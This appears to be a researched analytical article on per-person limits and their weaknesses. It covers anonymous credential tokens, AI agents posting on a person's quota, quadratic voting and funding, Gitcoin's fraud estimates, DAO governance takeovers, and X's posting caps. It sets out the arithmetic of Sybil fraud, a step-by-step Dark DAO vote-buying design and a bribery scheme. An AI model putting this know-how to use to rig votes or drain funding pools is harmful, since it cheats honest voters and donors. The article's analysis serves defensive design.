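Browser makers are working on a system in which the limit changes with the visitor's behaviour. In June 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare joined Mozilla Firefox, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge to develop Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). PACT builds on Privacy Pass, an anonymous token system researchers developed in 2018 to spare Tor users from repeated CAPTCHAs. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, Privacy Pass makes it hard to change someone's limit once they have their tokens.

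In PACT, a website that already knows the user, such as one where they have a subscription, gives the browser an anonymous endorsement. This website is called an Anchor. On another site, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance. The party that manages the limit, called a Moderator and often the site itself, learns only that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts. The Moderator can later raise the balance of a visitor who behaves well, lower it for one who doesn't, or refuse to renew the credential, without learning who the visitor is.

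*ACT* (2026), a draft specification for Anonymous Credit Tokens, shows how a balance can stay hidden. Someone with ten credits who wants to spend three reveals a one-time nullifier and proves that they have enough. The issuer checks that the nullifier is new, then signs a token for the remaining seven credits without seeing that number. It learns only that the person had at least three credits.

This allows abusers to be punished while remaining anonymous, but PACT does not count people. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft of the protocols behind PACT, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) calculate an abuser's total access as X × E. X is the number of requests that one credential allows before the Moderator revokes it, and E is the number of endorsements the abuser holds.

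The limit therefore works only to the extent that endorsements are scarce. Mozilla calls email addresses and phone numbers "naturally scarce", but at the American prices in the Cambridge index, 1,000 endorsements based on phone numbers might cost only $260. The Moderator also cannot tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give every newcomer the same initial access, in practice the level it would give someone endorsed by its weakest Anchor. PACT should work well against a program that floods a site with requests, but it looks weaker against a thousand fake personas that earn more access by behaving well.

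MoLE could also use official identity documents. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) includes a method for proving that one holds a valid digital document without revealing who issued it. Each document produces one nullifier per epoch. But the protocol does not limit how many documents one person can get unless the issuer takes part as an Anchor. Another problem, raised by Porcelli, is that this nullifier does not depend on the site. Sites that accept it in the same epoch can recognise the visitor by it, and if they share a rule against repeats, the visitor can use only one of them. The drafts date from July 2026 and are not final.

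### Programs that spend a person's quota

A token or nullifier shows that a person's credential is behind an action, but not that the person took it. If someone lets an AI program post for them, the program sends the same proof they would, so the site cannot tell the difference. The same is true if they rent their quota to somebody else.

Porcelli deliberately lets people delegate to a program, because the program uses up its owner's quota. In MoLE, the owner also bears the consequences if the program misbehaves. The shared quota keeps one person from posing as a crowd, but it doesn't keep AI text out of a debate. If 1,000 people each let a program write their five daily posts, all 5,000 posts are within the rules.

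Some services already count this way. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a tool that lets someone with a World ID delegate it to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained reports that in June World opened AgentKit to individuals and offered 500 hats for sale, limited to one per verified human regardless of how many agents that person ran. Exa, which sells web search to AI programs, applies its free-trial quota per World ID, so two agents with the same ID share one counter.

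Other services check less often. Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for AI agents, asks for proof of a human only when a session begins, and the session stays verified until it ends. A cap on the number of sessions would not limit what an agent does within each one.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had no effective limit on how many agents one owner could register. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed on the internet and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple script.

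Most registrations were probably empty accounts, so that average does not mean that a typical owner ran 88 active agents. Registering an agent took a single automated request, and a human was supposed to confirm it afterwards by email and with a post on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and 99.99% of them controlled exactly one agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented between January and October, about 12% of the 1.5 million. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that Moltbook's home page advertised more than 2.8 million agents in February.

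Moltbook did not limit posting at first, so a few accounts could dominate the discussion. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that enforced rules such as rate limits changed the agents' behaviour at once, while advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until Moltbook added it to the checklist that agents carry out.

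Li also tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents ran by themselves and which had people prompting them. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting, and the other 30% were unclear. An operator who knew about the test could change when an agent posts, so timing would be a poor basis for deciding whose posts to count.

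Limiting each X account to one agent would have changed almost nothing on Moltbook, because nearly every linked account already had only one. The number of X accounts also does not show how many people were involved. Phone verifications for all 106,916 accounts would have cost about $10,700 at the Cambridge index's average price for X.

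## What an extra identity is worth in quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Under a posting quota, ten credentials allow ten times as many posts as one. Quadratic voting and quadratic funding let people show how strongly they support something, and an extra identity can be worth more or less in them than under a quota. Depending on the version, an operator who doubles their identities gets about 1.4, 2 or 4 times the influence.

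### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits and pays v² credits to cast v votes on an issue. One vote costs one credit, but two votes for the same candidate cost four (*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, 2020). Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people have a reason to buy several votes only on the questions they care about most. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that this leads to efficient decisions under certain assumptions. One is that each voter has a single, verified identity (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, *Concave is the New Linear*, 2026).

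Suppose everyone gets B credits. Someone who spends them all on one issue casts √B votes, and an operator with k identities, each with its own budget, casts k√B. If B is 100, one person casts 10 votes and an operator with ten identities casts 100. A person with one identity would need 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes, while the operator needs only 1,000.

An ordinary ballot would also give ten identities ten times the weight of one. Quadratic voting gives them more than that if honest voters spread their credits across issues. With four issues on the ballot, a member who spends 25 credits on each casts five votes on each. An operator who cares about only one issue can spend all 100 credits on it and cast ten votes per identity, so ten identities match 20 such members.

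Some proposals for DAOs base each voter's credit budget on the tokens they own. An operator who creates k identities must then split the same budget of B credits among them. Each identity casts √(B/k) votes, for a total of √(kB). Ten identities sharing 100 credits cast about 32 votes, compared with 10 for a single identity holding all 100. Splitting would gain nothing under a rule of one token, one vote, so the incentive to pose as several people comes from the quadratic rule.

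Bennett and colleagues examined whether transaction fees would prevent such splitting. If each wallet costs c tokens in fees, an attacker does best by putting c tokens in each one, and A tokens then yield about A ÷ (2√c) votes. With 10,000 tokens and a one-token fee, the attacker can fill 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single wallet. Raising the fee to four tokens only halves the attacker's total, and at any fee the number of votes is still proportional to the number of tokens.

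They also replayed the ten latest votes at each of five large DAOs as if they had been held under quadratic voting. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need $302.6 million on average to match the votes of everyone who took part under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, $74,900 split among many wallets would be enough, while the same money in one wallet would buy 0.38% of the votes needed. This assumes that each honest holder keeps their tokens in one wallet and that no additional holders vote to resist the attack.

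### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, apply the same idea to donations. People tend to give too little to projects that benefit many others, so a sponsor adds money to their gifts. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

(Σ√cᵢ)², summed over all its donors.

A single gift of $100 produces (√100)² = $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. A hundred gifts of $1 also total $100, but they produce (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

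An operator who owns a project can therefore make money by splitting one gift among many accounts. With k accounts giving $1 each, the match is k² − k dollars. One more account adds 2k dollars to the match, so the second account adds $2 and the 101st adds $200.

Few sponsors could afford these sums, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction α of the match. In their example, α is 0.1 and one person poses as 20 people, giving x dollars under each name. By their calculation, the person pays 20x and receives 40x, and such fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, or more than ten in this case. But they leave out the part of their formula that passes on the gifts themselves. If we include it, the person receives 58x, and even two identities are enough to make a profit.

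Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, instead limits its spending by scaling down all projects' matches to fit a fixed pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000 a round. One project's fake donors therefore take money from the other projects as well as from the sponsor.

### Gitcoin's fake donors

Gitcoin says that, starting with its seventh round, it worked with the firm BlockScience on a model to flag suspicious donors. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and human reviewers supervised its judgments. To estimate how much money the fake accounts had moved, Bernardineli (2021) recalculated the matches without the flagged users. Gitcoin calls this estimate the "fraud tax".

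The amount of fraud varied greatly between rounds. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4% of users were fake (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 9.3%). The fraud tax was only 0.61% of funding. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) reported that the team flagged 27.9% of users and 21.7% of contributions in the next round. In round 13, the share of users flagged fell to 11.9%.

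It rose again in round 14. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* counts 16,073 of 44,886 contributors (36%) as suspect, and they made 27% of the contributions. Gitcoin excluded them from the matching calculation and estimated that this prevented a fraud tax of $879,000, or 25.4%. Many of the accounts' owners were apparently hoping for an airdrop rather than matching money. Airdrops are free distributions of tokens that blockchain projects sometimes make to past users, and having more accounts gave the owners more chances to receive one. Their donations still redirected the matching pool.

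These percentages depend partly on the team's model settings, which in rounds 11 and 12 put more weight on avoiding false accusations than on overall accuracy. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13* (Bernardineli, 2022) put the efficiency of the process at 84% and concluded that it flagged fewer fakes than human reviewers would have. The reviewers' opinions were also the standard for judging the model, so none of these figures would count a fake account that looked honest to them.

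### The cost of forgery

Gitcoin also tried to limit the influence of fake accounts that had not been detected. Its "trust bonus" gave more weight to gifts from donors who had passed more identity checks. Gitcoin Passport, an identity score built on similar checks, involves linking social media accounts and paying some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Users can also raise their score by locking up Gitcoin's tokens, which is easiest for people with money to spare.

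The useful measure of such a score is its cost of forgery, the amount an operator would have to spend to get a fake identity past it. That cost has to exceed what the identity can earn, which in quadratic funding depends on how many other fakes the operator has.

In a quadratic funding round with a $100,000 pool, suppose the honest projects' matches would total $990,000 before scaling. An operator whose accounts each give $1 to the operator's own project would earn a match of about $990 with 100 accounts, or $10 per account, and about $50,200 with 1,000 accounts, or $50 per account. If a forged identity costs $5, the operator loses money with 40 accounts but profits with 100. An identity would have to cost about $50 to make the scheme unprofitable at every number of accounts. The average price of an American phone verification in the Cambridge index is 26 cents.

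Even $50 would not be enough if the accounts gave more than a dollar. The operator gets the gifts back through the project, so large gifts cost little beyond the temporary use of the money. In the same example, two accounts giving $1 million each would take about two-thirds of the pool. Gitcoin partly defends against this by vetting projects by hand and, in most rounds, capping the share of the pool that one project can receive.

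Bennett and colleagues similarly conclude that, in voting, personhood checks restrain a wealthy attacker only if credentials cost more than the attacker expects to win. They warn that second-hand credentials may cost far less than control of a DAO's treasury is worth.

Gitcoin's figures do not show how much identity scoring reduced fraud. The *GR15 Fraud Report* says that a new scoring system replaced the BlockScience model in round 15, so a change in the number of suspects after that could reflect either different donors or the new scoring system.

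### Real people who act together

Some bodies know exactly who their voters are. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills, giving each member 100 credits. Taiwan's government has used quadratic funding, according to *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023). A legislature has little reason to worry about invented members, but its real members can still coordinate.

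Suppose two legislators have 100 credits each, and each cares only about a different bill. Acting separately, each casts 10 votes for their own bill. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both bills, each bill receives 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain by a factor of √2 for Optimism, a blockchain network whose voters cannot split their votes among wallets. If nine legislators who each want a different bill split their credits equally among all nine, each bill receives 30 votes.

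People who agree on an issue can also save credits by colluding. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people casting one vote each need only 10 in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) counts such a deal as beneficial only if it makes at least one member of the group better off and none worse off. Side payments make such deals easier to arrange, because someone with strong views can compensate people who don't care. Soon after first writing about quadratic voting, the economist Robin Hanson raised collusion as his main worry in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*.

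Project owners can make a similar bargain in quadratic funding. Two owners who each give $100 to their own project get no match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives $200. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, notes that an owner who shares while the other does not loses $50. But Gitcoin's projects can take part in multiple rounds, so an owner who cheats may lose a useful partner.

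Buterin and colleagues also reply mainly that cartel members are tempted to cheat. In their example, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project they own together, and α is again 0.1. The project receives $1 million, or $10,000 per member. If one member gives nothing, that member still receives $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, ending up with $801 more than by contributing. If enough members reason this way, the cartel collapses.

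This works against a group whose members decide for themselves, but not against an operator who controls all 100 accounts, because no one else can use those accounts to cheat the operator. Identity checks do not rule out that kind of control. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) found that puppeteers ran many of the verified accounts on Idena.

### How large a conspiracy has to be

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calculated how many colluders it would take to do serious harm in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage. In his model, people buy votes with their own money. If nobody suspects a conspiracy, three to seven people with the most extreme preferences are enough. If each member must also have no reason to leave the agreement, the group needs nearly 100 people. If the public expects collusion and buys more votes in response, the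 group needs about 1,000. Weyl thought the authorities would probably notice a group that large.

One person posing as many could do damage with one or two dozen identities if nobody suspected the fraud, but would need hundreds of thousands if everyone knew about it. Weyl expected even the smaller fraud to attract attention, because the person would have to buy so many votes. The version of *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* published in 2017 concludes that individual incentives or public reactions deter collusion and fraud "except on a very large scale". Weyl calls his results approximations that he has not fully proved.

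They also apply only loosely to a system that gives each person a fixed number of credits. Two dozen fakes with 100 credits each could cast only 240 votes on one issue, too few to matter in an electorate of millions but enough to decide a vote in a DAO or an online community where a few dozen people take part. Honest members would also find it harder to respond, because they could not buy more credits and would have to take them from other issues.

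### Reducing the match for each pair of donors

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, later proposed a limit on what any two donors can earn together. In ordinary quadratic funding, a pair who give cᵢ and cⱼ to the same project add 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to its match. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, he multiplies this by

M ÷ (M + T)

where M is a sum the organisers choose and T measures how much the two donors have given to the same projects, adding up √(cᵢcⱼ) for each project. The more often two people support the same things, the more the formula treats them as a team that needs less help from the sponsor.

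If M is $10, no pair of accounts can earn more than $20 in matching funds, however much they give. This stops two rich accounts from emptying the pool. But k accounts can still earn up to k(k − 1)M in total, and the limit barely reduces the match for a thousand accounts giving a dollar each. The limit therefore makes it more important to stop one operator from getting many credentials.

The scheme also reduces the match for honest people who agree. Suppose that 100 people who care about the climate each give $1 to the same ten projects. For every pair, T is 10, so their match falls by half. A reader objected that the scheme would discriminate against active groups of like-minded people. Buterin conceded that it penalises genuinely strong preferences more than the ordinary formula does. But he argued that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate, and that the sponsor should do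 more for projects that bring different groups together. His argument is stronger for a village with its own council and taxes than for 100 strangers who agree about the climate.

### Reducing the match for groups

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen argue that a funding rule cannot distinguish honest cooperation from conspiracy, because the two look the same mathematically. They propose giving more funding to projects whose supporters differ from one another. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes how Gitcoin put this into practice with Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding (CO-QF).

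CO-QF compares groups of donors instead of individual donors. For each pair of groups, it totals the gifts to a project from people who belong only to the first group and the gifts from people who belong only to the second, then multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. If either total is zero, that pair adds nothing to the match.

The table compares the rules for gifts that total $100. The amounts are before scaling, the pairwise limit uses an M of $10, and the donors have no other projects in common.

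| Donors | Ordinary match | With the pairwise limit | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, each in a separate group | $9,900 | $9,000 | $9,900 |
| 100 people in ten groups of ten | $9,900 | $9,000 | $900 |
| 100 people in one group | $9,900 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Two people in one group | $100 | $17 | $0 |

CO-QF does far more than the pairwise limit against 100 small fake donors if the organisers recognise them as a group. Gitcoin found this difficult because only about 20% of its donors had public blockchain records of the events they attended or the organisations they belonged to. It then tried grouping people who had given to exactly the same set of projects, but an operator could evade this by having each fake donor also give a little to a different set of other projects.

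Gitcoin finally made each project a group and placed donors in the groups of all the projects they supported, in proportion to their gifts. Small gifts to other projects now make an account look only slightly different. But an honest donor who gives to only one project adds nothing to its match, and a project gets no match if all its supporters choose the same set of projects. One of the people who managed Gitcoin's funding rounds complained that donors who had independently reached the same conclusion "start getting penalized".

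An earlier, stricter version reduced a gift further if the donor had any connection to the other group in the comparison. Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that this affected every gift, and the projects received nearly equal funding. Staff and applicants worried that good projects no longer stood out, so Miller and colleagues gave up the stronger mathematical guarantee.

Of the 38 rounds held after the later version, CO-QF, arrived in late 2023, 32 used it alone or blended with the ordinary formula, and they paid out about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers, who all thought it distributed money better. Six had complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. But four feared that people now had less reason to take part, since a donation might not increase a project's match. The sample is small, and one of the researchers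 had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

In simulations with 25 donors and one project, CO-QF produced at least as much total benefit as the ordinary formula, even when the groups poorly reflected who cared about whom. Every simulated donor represented a real person, so the result provides little evidence about fraud.

Miller and colleagues also show how to use the method for voting, by taking the square root of the CO-QF total. If 100 people from one group each spend one credit on an issue, they count for 10 votes instead of 100. This discount is harder to defend in an election than in a grant round. Members of a minority may vote alike because a law affects them in the same way, and the discount would reduce their influence when they agreed most.

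An operator may not need any accounts to get around these discounts. In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one reader suggested that two conspirators, instead of giving to the same projects, could run campaigns persuading strangers to support fake ones. Buterin agreed that this was a risk, and doubted that any funding method could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that has tricked them into thinking it does. The donors would be unconnected real people spending their own money, so neither an identity check nor a discount would stop the match.

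## Fake voters and bought votes in DAOs

Most DAOs give one vote per token, so an attacker who poses as several people gains no extra votes and needs money instead. Some online communities give one vote to each verified person or account, so every fake identity adds a vote. Checking that voters are unique can protect only the second kind of vote, but the term "governance attack" covers takeovers of both.

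Extra wallets can still mislead people who watch a token vote. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a holder who spreads 51% of the tokens over many addresses. The DAO then looks as if many people run it, although one person decides everything. A few rules also count wallets directly. Butter, a platform that uses prediction markets to choose which projects a DAO should fund, can require each winner to have support from a minimum number of wallets, all of which one operator could supply.

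### Takeovers that needed money

Several DAO thefts in 2026 required no fake voters. In August, an attacker spent about $951 on the governance tokens of Term Labs, a decentralised finance project, and used the votes to drain roughly $8.5 million from its investment vaults, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). The attacker could buy control so cheaply because the tokens were thinly traded.

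Neutron, a blockchain whose active development had stopped in June, had the same weakness. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to take over two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before the network's operators halted it.

The attackers who took $20 million from BonkDAO in July had bought up votes, according to Antipov's *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (2026). At YAM Finance, an attacker gathered about 504,000 tokens, enough to submit a proposal that endangered $337,000, according to Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that a last-minute vote in October gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and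 about $1 million in collateral was then moved.

Some earlier attackers used flash loans, which are large loans that must be repaid within the same transaction. If a DAO counts the tokens a voter holds at the moment of voting, an attacker can borrow tokens and pass a proposal that pays out the treasury before repaying the loan. Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026) describes the usual defence of counting the tokens each wallet held at an earlier moment. Attackers then have to buy tokens or borrow them for longer. Many DAOs also delay executing proposals, which gives members time to react.

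One vote per verified person would have made these attacks harder, because someone who bought a thousand tokens would still have only one vote. To get more votes, the attacker would have had to create fake voters or recruit real ones.

### Wallet farms in token giveaways

Sybil attacks matter in token-weighted DAOs when the tokens are first handed out. Many projects distribute governance tokens through airdrops and often limit how much each wallet can receive. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, an operator who makes 50 wallets look like active users can collect 50,000 tokens and move them into one wallet. In later votes those tokens count as 50,000 votes, and the vote count doesn't show that the holder got them by posing as 50 people.

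Airdrop organisers look for wallets with a common owner before they hand out tokens. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) tested a two-step method on data from Hop Protocol, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The method first groups wallets that acted similarly, then looks for regular token transfers within each group. The second step matters because honest people who follow the same online guide may act alike, but they have little reason to keep sending one another tokens.

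Token transfers after an airdrop can also reveal a Sybil operator. *Airdrops* (2023) mapped the Gemstone airdrop and found Sybil accounts sending their tokens to the same privately built exchange. But by then the project has already distributed the tokens and may be unable to recover them.

Both methods infer ownership from behaviour, so they can exclude honest people, such as a family that funds all its wallets from one account. Organisers could spare most families by excluding only groups of more than 20 wallets, but an operator could then keep 1,000 wallets in 50 groups of 20, with no transfers between groups. A personhood credential would avoid this guesswork but would exclude users who don't have one.

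### Attacks on one vote per account

Idena is the best-documented case of a one-person-one-vote system being captured, mostly by puppeteers who each controlled many accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022.

Event Horizon uses one-vote-per-account voting to direct a block of token votes. In 2025, holders of ARB, the governance token of the Ethereum-based network Arbitrum, had lent it about 7 million votes in return for a yield. About 200 passes carry one vote each, and a majority of the passes that vote directs the whole block. If only 21 passes vote, 11 of them can control all 7 million votes. Each pass also comes with an AI agent that can vote by itself on the owner's instructions, so someone who collected 11 passes could vote with all of them with little effort.

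*An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, by Colebrander and Nave, raises the possibility of Sybil attacks on Event Horizon. Event Horizon's team told Colebrander and Nave it had safeguards, and the paper reports no actual attack.

### Adding votes and switching votes

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal, each with one vote, and it passes by 5,200 to 4,800. An operator can defeat it in three ways.

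| Method | Number needed | Votes against and for | Does a perfect uniqueness check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add fake voters | 401 | 5,201 to 5,200 | Yes |
| Pay people who would not have voted | 401 | 5,201 to 5,200 | No |
| Pay supporters to switch sides | 201 | 5,001 to 4,999 | No |

An added vote narrows the gap by one, while a switched vote narrows it by two because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. To overturn a margin of m votes, the operator needs m + 1 added votes or just over m/2 switched ones.

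Fake voters can still be cheaper than bought votes. If an account needs only phone verification, at the average American price of 26 cents, 401 fake voters cost about $104. Paying supporters to switch sides would be cheaper only if they sold their votes for less than about 52 cents each.

A perfect uniqueness check removes the fake voters, so the operator has to pay real people whatever they ask. At $5 a vote, switching 201 votes costs $1,005, about ten times as much as the fakes. That price depends on how much people value their votes, though, and many people who do not bother to vote may value them very little.

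### Open vote markets

LobbyFi sold DAO votes in public. Token holders delegate their votes to it but keep their tokens. LobbyFi then sells the whole block for each proposal, at a fixed price or by auction, and abstains if nobody bids enough. In early 2025 it held about 19 million votes in Arbitrum's DAO, more than 92% of them from a single wallet.

The votes were cheap. *DAO Discussion*, the Arbitrum Foundation's post opening a debate about the practice, describes a buyer who paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in a committee election in April 2025. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. LobbyFi estimated that a seat would earn its holder about 66 ether, so the votes cost less than 8% of the expected earnings. In an earlier vote, a buyer paid only 0.0652 ether, about $130, for about 20.1 million votes, or less than a cent per thousand.

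Demand was low too. Colebrander and Nave calculated that LobbyFi could have earned 81 ether in the first quarter of 2025 by selling its block at the fixed price on every proposal. Its actual sales came to 5.202 ether.

Most of these votes had been idle, so buying them is like paying nonvoters to turn out. A bought block has to exceed the whole margin to change a yes-or-no result, and the winning side in a DAO vote usually gets more than 80%. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be reasonably sure of forcing a harmful proposal through Arbitrum's DAO. Vote markets and token lenders together could supply about 75 million.

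Elections are easier to swing because a few votes may separate the last winner from the first loser. In one example in their report, eight candidates compete for five seats, and a bloc with about 10% of the votes lifts the sixth-place candidate to fourth.

Even so, the buyer in the committee election failed. The purchase was public, and some delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, responded by backing other candidates. The same thing happened about half a year later, when the security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes to test the election for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's 12 members can make emergency changes to the network and veto the DAO's decisions. A reply to blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* put the price at 1.4 ether. Other delegates had held votes in reserve and used them to push the firm out of the top six, and it was not elected. The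 firm estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million tokens, then worth $8.5 million.

Bribery can also succeed. In 2022 Tribe DAO voted to compensate the victims of an $80 million theft and then reversed its decision. Two other projects, which had lost about $21 million between them, publicly offered Tribe's token holders roughly ten cents a token, more than $9 million in total, to support repayment. That September the DAO voted to repay all the victims. The bribes may not have been the only reason, since many members had supported repayment from the start.

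Several delegates argued against banning LobbyFi because buyers would make private deals instead. Both failed purchases in Arbitrum support their point, since delegates could resist only because they knew about the sales in time. But LobbyFi also let its customers rent votes after voting had opened. Nobody can gain votes by buying tokens that late, because Arbitrum counts the tokens each voter had when the vote opened.

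### Dark DAOs

In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a vote market hidden from outsiders. They called it a Dark DAO, a "decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely". Austgen and colleagues built the first working version.

Ordinary vote buying requires trust. The seller can take the money and vote the other way, and the buyer can refuse to pay. A Dark DAO removes both risks by controlling the secret key that the voter needs to sign a vote:

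1. A program creates the key inside sealed hardware, which keeps the key hidden even from the voter. The voter can ask the program to sign payments and other messages.
2. A buyer deposits money and names the vote they want.
3. If the voter accepts, the program refuses to sign that vote for the voter and lets the buyer have it signed instead.
4. The program pays the voter, who keeps the account, the tokens and all other votes.

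At October 2023 prices, a seller paid about a third of a cent in fees to set up an account, join and collect a bribe. Setting up the buyer's side of the market cost about two cents, not including the bribes. Because a sold vote looks like any other, even a suspicion that a Dark DAO exists could make people doubt a result.

This matters for per-person limits because the key can belong to a personhood credential. Austgen and colleagues name World ID's system, then called Worldcoin, as a possible target. The buyer would get the vote of a real, unique person without owning the credential. However, Austgen and colleagues built their version for token votes, so nobody has shown that it works on a personhood credential. A credential whose key never leaves the issuer's app might also be harder to capture. *Liquefaction* (2024), a later work on sharing control of keys, cites research that applied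 related techniques to social media accounts and government-issued identities. If those techniques work in practice, people could rent out posting quotas in the same way.

Nobody appears to have used a Dark DAO against Arbitrum. Colebrander and Nave compared the votes of 42,662 wallets on 69 proposals. Among wallets that had voted more than ten times, they found no group that always voted alike. This is weak evidence, because people who sell a single vote can vote differently on all the others.

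Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat in 2023, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs and a briber could talk to them directly. They expected the danger to grow as power spread, since a briber would then have to reach many small voters. Those voters would also sell for less, because one small vote rarely decides anything. By the paper's reasoning, a Dark DAO would be most useful under one person, one vote, which spreads power as widely as possible.

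A scheme by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó shows how low the price could fall. Suppose 10,001 people all want a proposal to pass. A buyer offers each of them one cent to vote against it, and promises full compensation to anyone whose vote turns out to be decisive. Each voter is a cent better off by accepting, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, the proposal loses by 10,001 votes. No single vote is decisive, so the buyer owes no compensation and pays only $100.01.

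The scheme assumes that voters believe the promise and have no moral objection to selling. If exactly 5,001 accept, each of their votes is decisive and the buyer owes all of them compensation. A Dark DAO would make the scheme more practical by making the promise enforceable and reaching enough voters.

### Secret ballots and proofs of control

A secret ballot discourages vote buying because the seller cannot prove how they voted. In 2019 Buterin proposed a version for blockchains called Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI). Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace their keys. A seller can show the buyer a vote signed with an old key, and the buyer cannot tell whether that vote will count. The coordinator can read the votes, so voters must trust the coordinator not to help a buyer.

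MACI does not work against a Dark DAO, because the sealed program holds the key and can block its replacement. Austgen and colleagues conclude that Dark DAOs "effectively break" the existing designs for preventing voters from proving how they voted.

Secrecy also makes bought votes harder for honest members to trace. Arbitrum's committee election hid individual ballots, and the candidate the buyer supported said nobody could verify where the 19.3 million votes had gone. The Foundation suggested that the DAO could disqualify bought votes, but the DAO would first have to identify them. AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment fund, proposed a milder rule for its 2026 council elections. A candidate who won only because of bought votes would have to win a second vote to keep the seat. AGV would need to know whom those votes had supported to apply the rule, but its elections also hide ballots.

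Another defence targets the sealed program. Before voting, a key's holder must give a "proof of complete knowledge", which shows that the whole key has been, or could have been, visible outside the sealed hardware. A Dark DAO cannot work under that condition, because a voter who knew the key could vote without the program. In 2023 Austgen and colleagues thought phones might soon be able to produce such proofs cheaply. But the proof shows only that no program has locked the voter out. A voter who knows the key can still give it to a buyer, or vote as the buyer asks.

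## Limits on posts, messages and accounts on social platforms

Social platforms have capped their users' activity for years, mostly to reduce spam and keep their servers running. Most of these caps apply to an account or phone number rather than a person. But they cover far more people than any DAO, and figures are available for some of them.

### X's posting cap

In May 2026 the social network X cut each account's daily limit from 2,400 posts to 50 posts and 200 replies. Accounts that pay for verification are exempt. The cheapest exemption costs $3 a month, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*.

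X says on its help page that its limits are meant to keep the service reliable by easing the strain on its systems. Social Media Today interpreted the new limits as a move against spam and also suggested two commercial motives: heavy posters might pay for an exemption, and less spam would improve the data behind X's chatbot, Grok.

X counts an account's activity on all devices and through the API together, so nobody gets a second allowance by posting through a program. It also splits the daily limit into half-hourly limits, which prevents an operator from using the whole day's allowance at once.

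But more accounts still mean more posts. A spammer who used to publish 2,400 posts a day from one account now needs 48 accounts. At the Cambridge index's average price of ten cents for an X verification, the phone checks would cost less than five dollars. Paying $3 for the exemption might be cheaper still. (The old figure of 2,400 remains further down X's help page, and may be the limit for paying accounts.)

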